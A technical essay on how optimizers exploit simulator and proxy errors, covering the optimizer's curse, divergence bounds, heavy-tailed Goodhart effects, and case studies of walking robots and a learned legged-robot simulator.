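Bridges had entered this regime before, although the theory had not covered it. Fuller and Zollman list ten suspension bridges that collapsed between 1818 and 1889, several of them because of wind or other oscillating forces. The engineer Henry Petroski, in American Scientist (2004), quotes a 1977 study of bridge failures by Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker, who attribute such accidents to the "unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour" after a run of successes in which engineers forget a method's limits of validity. According to WSDOT, engineers who have studied the original design with the 25-foot trusses believe it would still be standing.

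### Lucky errors inside the tested range

Regressional Goodhart arises among ordinary candidates well inside the validation domain, without any new physics and even when the simulator's errors average zero. It is the optimizer's curse described in the previous section, where the apparent best of three equally good options looked 0.85 standard deviations better than it was.

The size of the curse depends on how much the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the spacing equals one standard deviation of the error, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 on average and belongs to the best option 73 percent of the time. If the spacing is three standard deviations, the average overestimate falls to 0.07 and the choice is right 98 percent of the time. So the curse should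 be worst late in a search, when an optimizer is comparing candidates that are almost equally good.

Regressional Goodhart is also milder than extremal Goodhart. Suppose the real scores and the errors are independent, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Then, on average, half of any predicted score is real. A candidate with a predicted score of 4 will score about 2, and one with a predicted score of 6 about 3. The engineer is disappointed both times but is still right to choose the second candidate. The results can be worse if the errors have heavier tails. In the invented response, by contrast, moving from x = 10 to x = 20 raises the predicted score from 10 to 20 while the real score falls from 5 to zero, so the engineer would have done better to stop the search earlier.

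If the problem is only luck, there is a standard correction. Smith and Winkler use Bayesian analysis, which moves each estimate towards the value typical of such options. In the simplest case, the corrected estimate keeps this fraction of the option's predicted advantage over a typical one:

w = σ_S² / (σ_S² + σ_e²)

Here σ_S is the standard deviation of the real scores and σ_e is that of the errors. If σ_e is the same for every candidate, the correction lowers the winner's estimate but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change if σ_e is larger outside the validation domain. Suppose typical candidates score zero, σ_S is 0.5, and σ_e is 0.1 inside the domain and 1 outside it. A candidate inside the domain with a predicted score of 1 then has a corrected score of 0.96, while one outside it with a predicted score of 2 has a corrected score of 0.4.

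This would remove much of the incentive to leave the domain. But it requires a value for the typical error outside the domain, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that the errors there average zero, which isn't true of a simulator that leaves out a cost.

### Simulation optimization bias

The previous section gave an inequality for robot policies trained on randomly drawn physical parameters. Muratore and colleagues call the difference between its two sides the simulation optimization bias:

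b = E[max Ĵₙ(π)] − max E[J(π, ξ)]

Here ξ is one set of parameters, J(π, ξ) is the score of policy π with those parameters, and Ĵₙ(π) is its average score over n randomly drawn sets. The bias b is the average amount by which the winner's apparent score exceeds the best policy's true score.

The bias b cannot be negative, by Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. On any sets the team draws, the winning policy scores at least as well as the truly best policy, π*, because otherwise π* would have won. The winner's score averaged over draws is therefore at least the average score of π*. Nobody used the draws to choose π*, so its average score is its true score, and b is zero or more.

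In the earlier example of the slippery or rough floor, training on one random floor gives a bias of 5. With two floors, the team draws one of each type half the time and sees a score of 5. Otherwise it draws the same type twice and sees 10. The average is 7.5, so the bias is 2.5. The bias is about 1.2 with ten floors and about 0.4 with 100. Muratore and colleagues prove that, on average, adding a draw never increases the winner's apparent score.

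The simulation optimization bias can be close to zero while the reality gap remains large, because every draw uses the same equations. If those equations omit a swimming robot's wake, as they did for the robotic fish, taking more draws won't correct the omission.

### Telling the two apart

Three questions help to separate lucky errors from extremal ones. The table gives the answers one would expect in clear cases.

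| Question | Lucky errors | Model insufficiency | Change in regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the average error grow with distance from the tested conditions? | No | Yes, usually gradually | It may jump at the boundary |
| Does an independent estimate of the winner's score remove the overestimate? | Yes | Not if it uses the same simplification | Not if it uses the same equations |
| Does more data from the same range help? | Yes | Only if it reveals the missing term and someone adds it | No |

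To answer the first question fairly, engineers have to choose test candidates at each distance without looking at their predicted scores. In the previous section's example of 1,010 candidates, the errors outside the domain averaged zero but were ten times as widely scattered as those inside it. If someone built only the highest-scoring candidates, the measured overestimates would grow with distance, and luck would look like a systematic error. The signs of the errors also matter, because errors of +1 and −1 suggest scatter, while two errors of +1 suggest that the simulator is missing something.

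A common way to keep lucky errors from inflating the winner's score is to split the data in two, fit a model to each half, choose the winner with one model and score it with the other. Luck in the first half won't repeat in the second, but a mistake common to both models will. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how badly this method can fail.

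In a numerical version of their first example, an outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 as a treatment t increases from 0 to 0.99, then drops back to 0 at t = 1. An analyst has unlimited, noiseless data spread evenly over the whole range and fits a straight line through the origin. The best fit has a slope of 99.5 and is off by at most 1.5 over the first 99 percent of the range. But the optimizer chooses t = 1, where the line predicts 99.5 and the real outcome is 0. Splitting the data in half and fitting a line to each half does not reveal the error, because the two lines are identical.

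The cause is model insufficiency. A straight line can't fit a bend, so more data doesn't help. But t = 1 is inside the range of the data, so measuring the distance to the nearest test wouldn't reveal the error. The error is confined to one percent of the range, so it barely affects the usual accuracy figures, which are averages. An analyst who plotted the errors against t would see it at once.

The second example in Bastani and colleagues is closer to how people train learned simulators because it uses regularization, which pulls a model's coefficients towards zero so that it doesn't fit noise. An agency has sent nearly all refugees to city B and very few to city A. Some personal trait affects a refugee's chance of finding work equally in both cities. Because almost all the data come from B, training cannot determine whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B, and regularization splits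 the effect equally between the two possibilities. The model then wrongly predicts that people with low values of the trait would do better in A. A second model trained on new data splits the effect the same way, so it predicts the same false benefit.

This model could have represented the truth, and its error would disappear with enough data. An independent sample still isn't an independent check if the fitting method has the same bias each time. Bastani and colleagues also built a realistic simulation of refugee placement in which no policy could beat random assignment. Standard methods, which score a policy with a fitted model, still estimated employment gains of about 60 percent.

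The paper attributes all these failures to the "winner's curse", another name for the optimizer's curse, but the straight-line example is extremal Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. For someone with a disappointing design, the name is less useful than knowing whether repeated estimates and more data would fix the problem.

### Cases that mix the types

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the types of Goodhart failure often occur together, and that regressional Goodhart is always present when the proxy is inexact. Extremal and causal failures are the hardest to tell apart. In their example of a causal failure, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. The model was accurate for the empty site, and its error grows with the number of windmills, so one could equally call the failure extremal, because the planner had moved to a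 density outside the tested range.

In a later post, *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, Manheim illustrates extremal and causal failures with the example of filling a cup. Pouring until the water overflows is an extremal failure, because the same action has gone past a boundary. Moving the cup against a wall to catch more water, and breaking it, is a causal failure, because it involves a new variable and needs no extreme value. Manheim adds that a simulator with a wrong causal effect can lead to failures that nobody could detect in simulation.

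Real tests don't rule out extremal failures either. In another example from the post, designers remove weight from a rocket to save money. The rocket passes its tests, then fails in a situation they didn't test, because the lost weight had been providing strength. The post suggests treating extreme inputs, extreme scores and very narrow peaks in the score as warning signs. A long search alone isn't a warning sign, since it may only mean the search is inefficient. An optimizer could try a million combinations of springs and dampers without leaving the tested range.

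London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that closed three days after it opened in June 2000, combines extremal and causal failure. As Petroski explains in American Scientist, footbridge designers did not consider the small sideways forces that people exert as they walk. These forces had not mattered on earlier bridges, but the new one naturally swayed at close to the rhythm of walking. That part of the failure is extremal. Once the bridge began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. This part is causal, because a load that designers would normally treat as given now depended on the bridge. The Tacoma bridge had a similar feedback, with air in place of pedestrians.

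Simulators learned from data can mistake correlation for causation, which can mislead an optimizer even when no variable takes an extreme value. Suppose that the operators of a chemical plant open a cooling valve whenever a tank gets hot. A model trained on the plant's logs may associate an open valve with a high temperature, so an optimizer asked for a hotter tank opens the valve, and the tank cools. The valve position and the temperature both stay within their recorded ranges. But the logs contain few cases of an open valve on a cool tank, so an engineer who checked combinations of variables would find that the optimizer had left the tested conditions.

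## How much more accurate must a simulator become as search grows stronger?

If a team goes from trying a thousand candidates to trying a million, it may need a simulator anywhere from 1.5 to 32 times as accurate to keep the simulator's error on the winning candidate from growing. Even the largest improvement within the tested range may not be enough. The answer depends on how often large errors occur and on whether the larger search reaches conditions that nobody has tested.

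### If the error has a limit everywhere

The strongest guarantee requires a limit on the error at every candidate in the reachable set. As before, S(x) is the real score of candidate x and Ŝ(x) is its predicted score. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε, which here means the largest error and not measurement noise. Let x* be the candidate with the best real score and x̂ the one with the best predicted score. Then

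S(x̂) ≥ Ŝ(x̂) − ε ≥ Ŝ(x*) − ε ≥ S(x*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because no candidate has a higher predicted score than x̂. Under this limit, the chosen candidate falls short of the best one by at most 2ε however many candidates the optimizer compared, so a stronger search needs no extra accuracy.

The shortfall can come very close to 2ε. If ε is 1, the best candidate might have a true score of 10 and a predicted score of 9, while another has a true score of 8.1 and a predicted score of 9.1. The optimizer picks the second, which has a true score 1.9 below the best.

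It's the difference between errors that does the damage. With e again standing for the simulator's error, a worse candidate x can win only if

e(x) − e(x*) ≥ S(x*) − S(x)

A simulator that overestimates every candidate by 100 points therefore still picks the right one.

Validation does not supply ε, because it measures the error only at the tested points. Engineers could fill the gaps by assuming that the error changes by at most L for each unit of distance between conditions. A candidate at distance d from a test would then have an error at most Ld larger than the error measured in that test. But with n inputs, halving d everywhere multiplies the number of tests by 2ⁿ, and L is a guess where nobody has tested.

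The error may also have no useful limit. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) covers policies trained on a score that only approximates the real goal. In a traffic simulator, the goal was short commutes and the score was average speed. The trained policy made its cars block the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely, but drivers stuck on the ramps had arbitrarily long commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues find that in many realistic cases the score and the goal can differ by any amount in some states.

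### If engineers know only the average error

Let P be the distribution of conditions tested in validation, and Q the distribution of conditions that the optimizer's solutions bring about. Validation usually gives engineers the average error under P, E_P[e], and the standard deviation of the error, σ. They want to know the average error under Q, E_Q[e].

Two common measures of how far Q has moved from P are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence:

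KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x)

The sums run over all conditions x, and both measures are zero when Q and P are the same. Each gives a limit on how much the average error can rise:

E_Q[e] − E_P[e] ≤ σ √(2 KL(Q‖P))

E_Q[e] − E_P[e] ≤ σ √(χ²(Q‖P))

The chi-squared bound follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to e(x) − E_P[e] and Q(x)/P(x) − 1. Over P, the average of their product is at most the product of their root-mean-squares. The KL bound needs the extra assumption that large errors under P are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies the KL bound to the improvement in a language model's reward, but the same inequality holds for a simulator's error.

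Suppose a team has tested a drone simulator at speeds that average 10 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2. If an optimizer produces flights that average 12 with the same spread, the simulator's average error can rise by at most σ under the KL bound and 1.3σ under the chi-squared bound. If the flights average 16, the limits are 3σ and 90σ. To keep the same guarantee as the average speed rises from 12 to 16, the team would have to make σ three times smaller under the KL bound and about 69 times smaller under the chi-squared bound. The chi-squared bound requires the larger reduction because it assumes nothing about large errors except that σ is finite.

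Both bounds become infinite when Q includes conditions that have zero probability under P. If 1 percent of the optimizer's flights fall in a region that has probability p under P, that region contributes about 0.01 ln(0.01/p) to the KL divergence and about 0.01²/p to the chi-squared divergence. Both terms grow without limit as p approaches zero. The theorems of Mroueh and of Laidlaw and colleagues therefore exclude the case p = 0.

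A better proof could not remove this problem, because no formula based on measurements under P can limit the error in a region that P doesn't cover, even if σ is zero. Two simulators might agree at every condition P covers and differ by a thousand points elsewhere, and no measurement under P could tell them apart. Researchers who work on language models use the term "coverage" for the requirement that P include the regions a search might reach, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) lists about ten theoretical papers whose guarantees depend on it.

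A single optimized wing is an extreme case because Q is then one point, which has probability zero under P if P spreads smoothly over a continuous range. The bounds are more useful for policies, which pass through many conditions.

For policies, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version in terms of r, the correlation between predicted and real scores under the ordinary behaviour P:

G ≥ (1/r) × (Ĝ − √((1 − r²) χ²(Q‖P)))

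G is the gain in the real score over ordinary behaviour and Ĝ is the gain in the predicted score, both measured in standard deviations under P. If Ĝ is 2 and r is 0.9, the real score is sure to improve as long as the chi-squared divergence is below 21. If r is 0.99, the limit is 201. It is about ten times higher because the share of variance that the simulator fails to explain, 1 − r², is about ten times smaller.

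Q has to describe the conditions a policy reaches, not just the commands it gives. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that gives simulated diabetes patients slightly less insulin at each step than the ordinary policy does. The two policies' actions look similar, but the patients given less insulin end up with glucose far outside the healthy range.

### What a thousandfold larger search costs

The simplest model of search is best-of-n selection, in which an optimizer draws n candidates at random from P and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. To see how far this moves from P, give each candidate a rank u, the share of P that scores below it. For a random candidate, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, the probability density of u is nuⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence between the two is

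KL = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of n candidates shifts the output distribution away from the original by a KL divergence of 5.9 nats for a thousand candidates and 12.8 nats for a million. Best-of-n is a weak form of search because this divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Researchers at OpenAI note that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the roughly 10 nats they typically reached with reinforcement learning.

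Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper limit on the divergence when the set of outcomes is finite. With two equally likely outcomes, for example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the n draws are unlikely to include the same candidate twice, as with designs that have continuous dimensions.

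Best-of-n proposes only candidates that P could produce, so it separates the effect of luck (the optimizer's curse) from the effect of leaving the tested range. In the worst case, all the candidates are equally good and the winner is the one with the largest error. The table shows how that error grows.

| | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 | Cut in error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of n normal errors, in units of σ | 3.24 | 4.87 | 1.5-fold |
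| KL bound, in units of σ | 3.44 | 5.06 | 1.5-fold |
| Largest of n power-law errors, in units of the smallest | 56 | 1,772 | 32-fold |
| Chi-squared bound, in units of σ | 22 | 707 | 32-fold |

The values for normal errors use an approximation from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), which puts the largest of n errors at about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations. The power-law errors have a tail exponent of 2, so an error twice as large is a quarter as common. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that the largest of n such values grows as the square root of n, so a search a thousand times larger multiplies the winner's error by √1000, or about 32.

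According to Mroueh, the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. The chi-squared bound scales with the square root of the divergence, so it grows as √n too. The rates match because an exponent of 2 is the borderline at which the standard deviation becomes infinite, and the bound must hold for every distribution whose standard deviation is finite.

If the error does stay within ε everywhere, the harm it can do soon levels off as the search grows. Mroueh's results imply that the gain in the real score falls short of the gain in the predicted score by at most 0.5ε with 2 candidates, about 1.4ε with 10, and just under 2ε with 1,000. Searching a million candidates barely raises that limit.

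The applicable row of the table depends partly on how fast the simulator's error grows as conditions become less ordinary. Suppose the candidates' speeds follow a normal distribution, and the most extreme candidate moves from 3.24 to 4.87 standard deviations above average. An error proportional to that distance grows 1.5-fold. If the error rises with the square of the distance, as a neglected drag force might, it grows 2.3-fold, and if it rises with the cube, it grows 3.4-fold. An error that is multiplied by e (about 2.7) for each standard deviation grows fivefold. So errors can have a heavy tail even when no candidate is extremely unusual.

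### When heavy-tailed errors cancel the gain

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a search can end up achieving nothing when the error e has a heavy tail. In the relevant part of the paper, the search keeps only candidates whose predicted score S + e is at least t, and then raises t.

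Their theorem has three main conditions. The real score S and the error e are independent, e has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger technical sense), and the tail of S is lighter than that of e by more than a factor of t. Then, as t increases,

E[S | S + e ≥ t] → E[S]

The left side is the average real score of the candidates that pass the threshold, and the right side is the average of all candidates. In the limit, the engineers do no better on average than if they had chosen at random. If the tail of e is instead lighter than any exponential, as with normal errors, and S has no upper bound, the average real score of the selected candidates grows without bound.

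Suppose real scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, errors above t occur with probability 1/t², and the search finds a candidate with a predicted score of 20. An error of at least 20 occurs once in 400 candidates. A real score of at least 4 occurs about once in 30,000, and a candidate with a real score of 4 would still need an error of at least 16, which occurs once in 256. So the search has almost certainly found an ordinary candidate with a huge error. If the errors were also normally distributed, very large errors and very high real scores would both be so rare that the candidate would most likely combine a fairly high real score with a fairly large error.

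*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post by Thomas and Kwa that the paper grew out of, plots an example in which the average real score rises under mild selection, then falls back as selection gets stronger. One reader objected to the word "catastrophic" because the search ends up no worse than where it started. The reply was that independence rules out anything worse, and that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall but the post wasn't meant to model it.

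Heavy tails also explain why the KL bound needed its extra assumption. Suppose errors above t occur with probability 1/t³, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion. A search that makes them occur once in a thousand raises the average error by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.013. A search that makes errors above a million occur once in a million also raises the average by about 1.5, but with a KL divergence of only 0.00003. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed distribution, the average can rise by any amount while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The chi-squared divergence is large in both examples, at about a thousand in the first and a million in the second.

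### When the error depends on the real score

The assumption that error is independent of true performance is hard to defend for a simulator. A drone's speed, for example, shortens its lap and also determines how much drag the simulator neglects. A reader of Thomas and Kwa's post objected more generally that extremal failures look nothing like independent noise.

Kwa and colleagues agree that the assumption seems to fail in practice, and they give an example in which its failure limits the gain from selection. Real scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The simulator is exact for candidates that score above 1 or below −1, and has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for those in between. Under strong selection, this simulator does worse than one with the same errors everywhere, even though it is more accurate. With the errors everywhere, stronger selection raises the average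 real score without limit. Here, the highest predicted scores come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with lucky errors, so the gain stops. The paper is right about this, but it gives the limit of the average real score as 0. The limit should be 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre candidates.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop independence and work out two cases. In the first, real scores and errors are jointly normal, with an average of zero. Write a for the variance of the real scores, b for the variance of the errors and c for their covariance, which is negative if worse candidates get larger overestimates. When a search keeps only candidates with predicted scores above a high threshold m, their average real score is approximately

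m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which makes the fraction positive, so more selection always helps. If the errors vary more than the real scores, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5 it is −0.25, so each extra predicted point lowers the real score by a quarter of a point. Halving every error changes b to 1 and c to −0.75, and the fraction becomes +0.5. In this model, the simulator has to pass a threshold of accuracy, which in this example means cutting every error by more than a third. Beyond that threshold, a stronger search keeps improving the real score even if the simulator becomes no more accurate.

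The second case is much worse because selection drives the real score towards zero, its lowest possible value. Real scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the errors have a power-law tail and tend to be largest where the real score is smallest. With a tail exponent of 2, candidates with predicted scores above 30 have an average real score of about 0.001. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law, where further optimization does harm, as opposed to the weak form, where it is merely useless.

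In this example, a lighter tail makes the real score fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case suggests. So measuring the tail of a simulator's errors isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues had the same difficulty with models that score the output of language models. The scores seemed to have light tails, but other researchers had found that optimizing such scores too hard lowers quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect dependence is the reason.

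### A score that points in slightly the wrong direction

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation that doesn't require random errors. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's score is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The score is therefore linear in the frequencies, so it rises fastest in one fixed direction. The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces. The angle θ between the directions in which the proxy score and the real score rise fastest measures how inaccurate the proxy is.

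If θ is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves to increase the proxy score also improves the real score at first. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may reduce the real score. The same can happen at each later face. The risk increases as the search goes on because the proxy score rises more slowly after each turn.

A variant of an example from the comments on the blog post *Constructing Goodhart* shows this with a disc in place of the solid. A team can choose any x and y with x² + y² ≤ 2. The real score is x + y, but the team can measure only x, so θ is 45 degrees. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, the search increases x until it reaches the edge of the disc at (1, 1), and the real score rises from 1 to 2, the best possible. The search can then increase x only by reducing y, so it moves along the edge to (1.41, 0), and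 the real score falls to 1.41.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that a search avoids such a fall if it stops once the proxy score's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. In the disc, the gain is 1 on the way to the edge, drops to 0.71 at (1, 1), and keeps falling from there. Since sin 45° is 0.71, the rule stops the search at (1, 1), which is exactly the right point. A more accurate proxy permits a longer search. If θ is 6 degrees, the search can continue until the gain is about a tenth of the steepest possible.

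The rule is safe because it is based on the worst case, so it can stop too early. If the real score were x − y, which is also 45 degrees from x, stopping at (1, 1) would give a real score of 0, while continuing to (1.41, 0) would give 1.41. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial problems, such as finding a way across a grid, with randomly generated scores. Without the rule, the real score rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the achievable reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem. It also requires a reliable upper limit on θ.

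The theory covers a simulator whose equations of motion are right but whose scoring is wrong, such as one that tracks a robot's motion correctly but leaves energy use out of the score. If the equations of motion are also wrong, the simulator has the wrong solid as well as the wrong direction.

### A constructed example with a sine curve

In a constructed example, the real score is sin x, and the simulators are the polynomials that approximate it near zero, known as Taylor polynomials:

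x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + …

The order of a simulator is the highest power it includes. Engineers test each simulator for x between 0 and 1, and an optimizer then searches from 0 to 6. The best real score is 1, at x = 1.57. A commenter on *Constructing Goodhart* suggested a similar case, in which optimizing part of the series for another curve leads to the worst possible value.

| Order | Largest error from 0 to 1 | Chosen x | Predicted score | Real score |
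|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 6 | 6.00 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 6 | 34.80 | −0.28 |
| 7 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 | 7.03 | −0.28 |
| 11 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the tested range, the order 9 simulator is about six million times as accurate as the order 1 simulator, yet the optimizer chooses the same x with both and gets the same bad result. The order 5 simulator is 800 times as accurate as order 1 in that range, but its prediction at x = 6 is much further from the truth than order 1's.

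The sign of the error explains the alternation. The first term that orders 1, 5 and 9 leave out is negative, like a missing penalty, so they overestimate the score at large x and draw the optimizer there. The first term that orders 3, 7 and 11 leave out is positive, so they underestimate the score at large x. The order 3 simulator predicts −30 at x = 6, an error of almost 30 points, so the 2ε bound allows a shortfall of nearly 60. The actual shortfall is 0.01, because the optimizer never goes near x = 6.

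Underestimates are harmless here only because the best real score lies just outside the tested range, where even order 3 is still fairly accurate. If the curve had a higher peak near x = 6, an optimizer using the order 3 simulator would miss it. Whether underestimating is safe also depends on the goal. With orders 3, 7 and 11, an optimizer looking for the lowest value of sin x would go to x = 6, where the real value is −0.28, instead of finding the true minimum of −1. Calling a simulator conservative therefore requires stating which quantity the optimizer will push and in which direction.

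Order 13 also overestimates, but it is safe because its error at x = 6 is 0.32, while the real score there is 1.28 below the best. By the condition derived from the first bound, an error smaller than that gap can't give x = 6 the highest simulated score.

This safety depends on the size of the reachable set. The order 13 simulator's prediction passes 1 again at about x = 6.4, so widening the search by a tenth is enough to mislead the optimizer. If the search runs from 0 to 10, the optimizer chooses x = 10, where the predicted score is 549 and the real score is −0.54. It also chooses x = 10 with the order 17 and order 21 simulators. Order 25, the next order that overestimates, is safe, and its largest error in the tested range is about 10⁻²⁸. Making the reachable set less than twice as wide has therefore made the accuracy required in the tested range about 10¹⁶ times as strict. However, a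 single test at x = 10 would have exposed each of the simulators that failed.

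## How wrong are simulators at the solutions that optimizers choose?

Measuring a simulator's error on a winning solution requires building and testing that solution, or at least running it in a more accurate simulator. Testing many losing candidates as well shows whether the winner's error is unusual. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, tested both the winner and many losing candidates on a small walking robot.

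### A four-legged robot and two maps

The robot came from a commercial kit and had eight motors, two in each leg. The team simulated it with Bullet, a general-purpose physics engine. Each motor follows a sine wave that repeats once a second, and two numbers between 0 and 1 determine the whole gait:

angle at time t = 75° × (±p₁ − p₂ sin(2πt − φ))

Here p₁ sets the angle around which a joint swings, and p₂ sets how far it swings. The sign in front of p₁ is positive for one diagonal pair of legs and negative for the other. The phase φ makes the lower joint of each leg lag a quarter of a cycle behind the upper one. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the gait that travelled farthest in 10 seconds.

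Over ten runs of the search, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the real robot. The standard deviation was 55 millimetres in simulation and 425 in reality. With an average of 411 and a spread that wide, at least one gait must have covered about 800 millimetres or more on the real robot. But the predicted distances were similar for all ten, so nobody could have used the simulation to pick out the better ones.

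Because the gaits had only two parameters, the team could map the whole range. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot, more than 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in simulation. They then interpolated between the real trials. As far as they knew, nobody had made such a pair of maps before.

The simulated and real maps both contain a large region of gaits that cover little ground, and the best gait in each covers about 1,500 millimetres. The simulator was therefore right about how far the robot could walk and about many of the gaits that don't work. But the simulated map has four main peaks, while the real one is noisier and seems to have only one that matters. Only one of the simulated peaks overlaps with the real one, and only in a small area. At a false peak in the top left corner of the map, the simulated robot travels far but the real one does very badly.

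A validation study that picked gaits at random would often have sampled the large region where both maps show poor gaits, and would have found good agreement there. An optimizer moves toward the peaks, where the maps differ most. The false peak covers a whole region of similar gaits, so it looks like a systematic, extremal error rather than a lucky error on one candidate.

Where the maps overlap, many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. Real and simulated movements in this area also looked alike. Mouret and colleagues later addressed the mismatch elsewhere by searching for gaits that the simulator could predict reliably.

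### Why contact and unstable gaits are hard to simulate

Mouret and colleagues blame most of the gap on two familiar weaknesses of simulators for legged robots. One is ground contact, where the simulator could not reproduce slipping accurately. A foot grips as long as the sideways force on it stays below the load on the foot times the friction coefficient. Suppose the simulator's coefficient is 0.8 and the real floor's is 0.6. With this error, a gentle gait that needs a coefficient of 0.3 still works on the real floor, but a vigorous gait that needs 0.7 grips in simulation and slips in reality.

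The simulator's other weakness is unstable gaits, in which the robot is often about to tip over. A small error in the predicted tilt stays small while the robot stands firmly on its feet, but grows once it is tipping. For a weight balanced on top of a 20-centimetre leg, an error of 1 degree becomes about 4 degrees after 0.3 seconds and about 17 after half a second. Fast gaits tend to involve more tipping and harder pushes against the ground, so optimizing for distance may favour the gaits that the simulator predicts worst.

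This is the strongest evidence of the three main cases, because the team used real hardware and measured the error across the whole search space. Its main limit is that it covers one inexpensive robot and one simulator. The paper also describes no earlier validation of the simulator, so the maps show that the error was much larger at the false peak than elsewhere, but not whether that peak lay outside a validation domain.

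### A learned simulator that had never recorded a fall

ANYmal D is a four-legged robot that weighs about 57 kilograms. The roboticists Li, Krause and Hutter built a learned simulator for it, called the Robotic World Model, and released their code, one trained model and a short recording. The independent researcher Joyjeet Singh rebuilt and tested the system in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, which includes results from November 2026.

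The simulator is a neural network that reads the robot's last 32 states and motor commands and predicts its next state, a fiftieth of a second later. Each state consists of 45 numbers, including the body's velocity and the angle of each joint. The program feeds each prediction back into the network to predict the following state. A policy trains on this predicted motion for two seconds at a time.

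The recording contains 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, and the robot never falls. Singh trained new simulators on it, trained policies inside them, and then tested the policies in another simulator, a model of the robot that Singh built by hand in the physics engine MuJoCo. No policy ran on hardware, so the study measures a gap between two simulators, not a reality gap. To check the MuJoCo model, Singh ran the developers' own policy in it, and that policy fell in only one of 80 episodes.

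| Simulator used to train the policy | Predicted score | Test episodes with a fall | Distance from the training data (developers' policy = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 2.07 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Three rebuilt simulators | 3.79 to 5.13 | 100% | 6.6 to 7.9 |

The distances compare the states and commands that each policy produced inside its simulator with those in the training data. The policies from the rebuilt simulators went several times further from the data than the developers' policy, and all of them failed. But their predicted scores were higher than that of the policy from the released model. Part of that difference may come from a penalty for uncertainty, which the rebuilt simulators lacked.

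At most one of 512 episodes in the rebuilt simulators ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in the test bed. Even when Singh gave these simulators the true motion before a fall, they predicted the fall at most 12 percent of the time. Falling is the main penalty for reckless movement, so a simulator that almost never predicts it is like a drone simulator without drag. The omission is harder to find here, because an engineer can see which forces are missing from an equation but has to search a recording to learn which events are missing from it.

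The lack of falls is a plausible cause, but Singh did not test it on its own. Singh later trained simulators on 6 million steps from the test bed, including clumsy policies and random motion. These simulators produced too many falls. In the one that trained longest, the developers' policy fell in 39 percent of episodes, while it never fell in the released model. Singh traced part of the problem to two mistakes in scaling and training the new simulators, so the experiment doesn't show that more varied data is useless.

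### An uncertainty estimate of the wrong size

The released model has five output heads, each of which predicts the next state. During training, the program subtracts a penalty from the policy's score based on how much these predictions disagree. If the disagreement matched the error, the penalty would remove much of the reward for going where the simulator is wrong.

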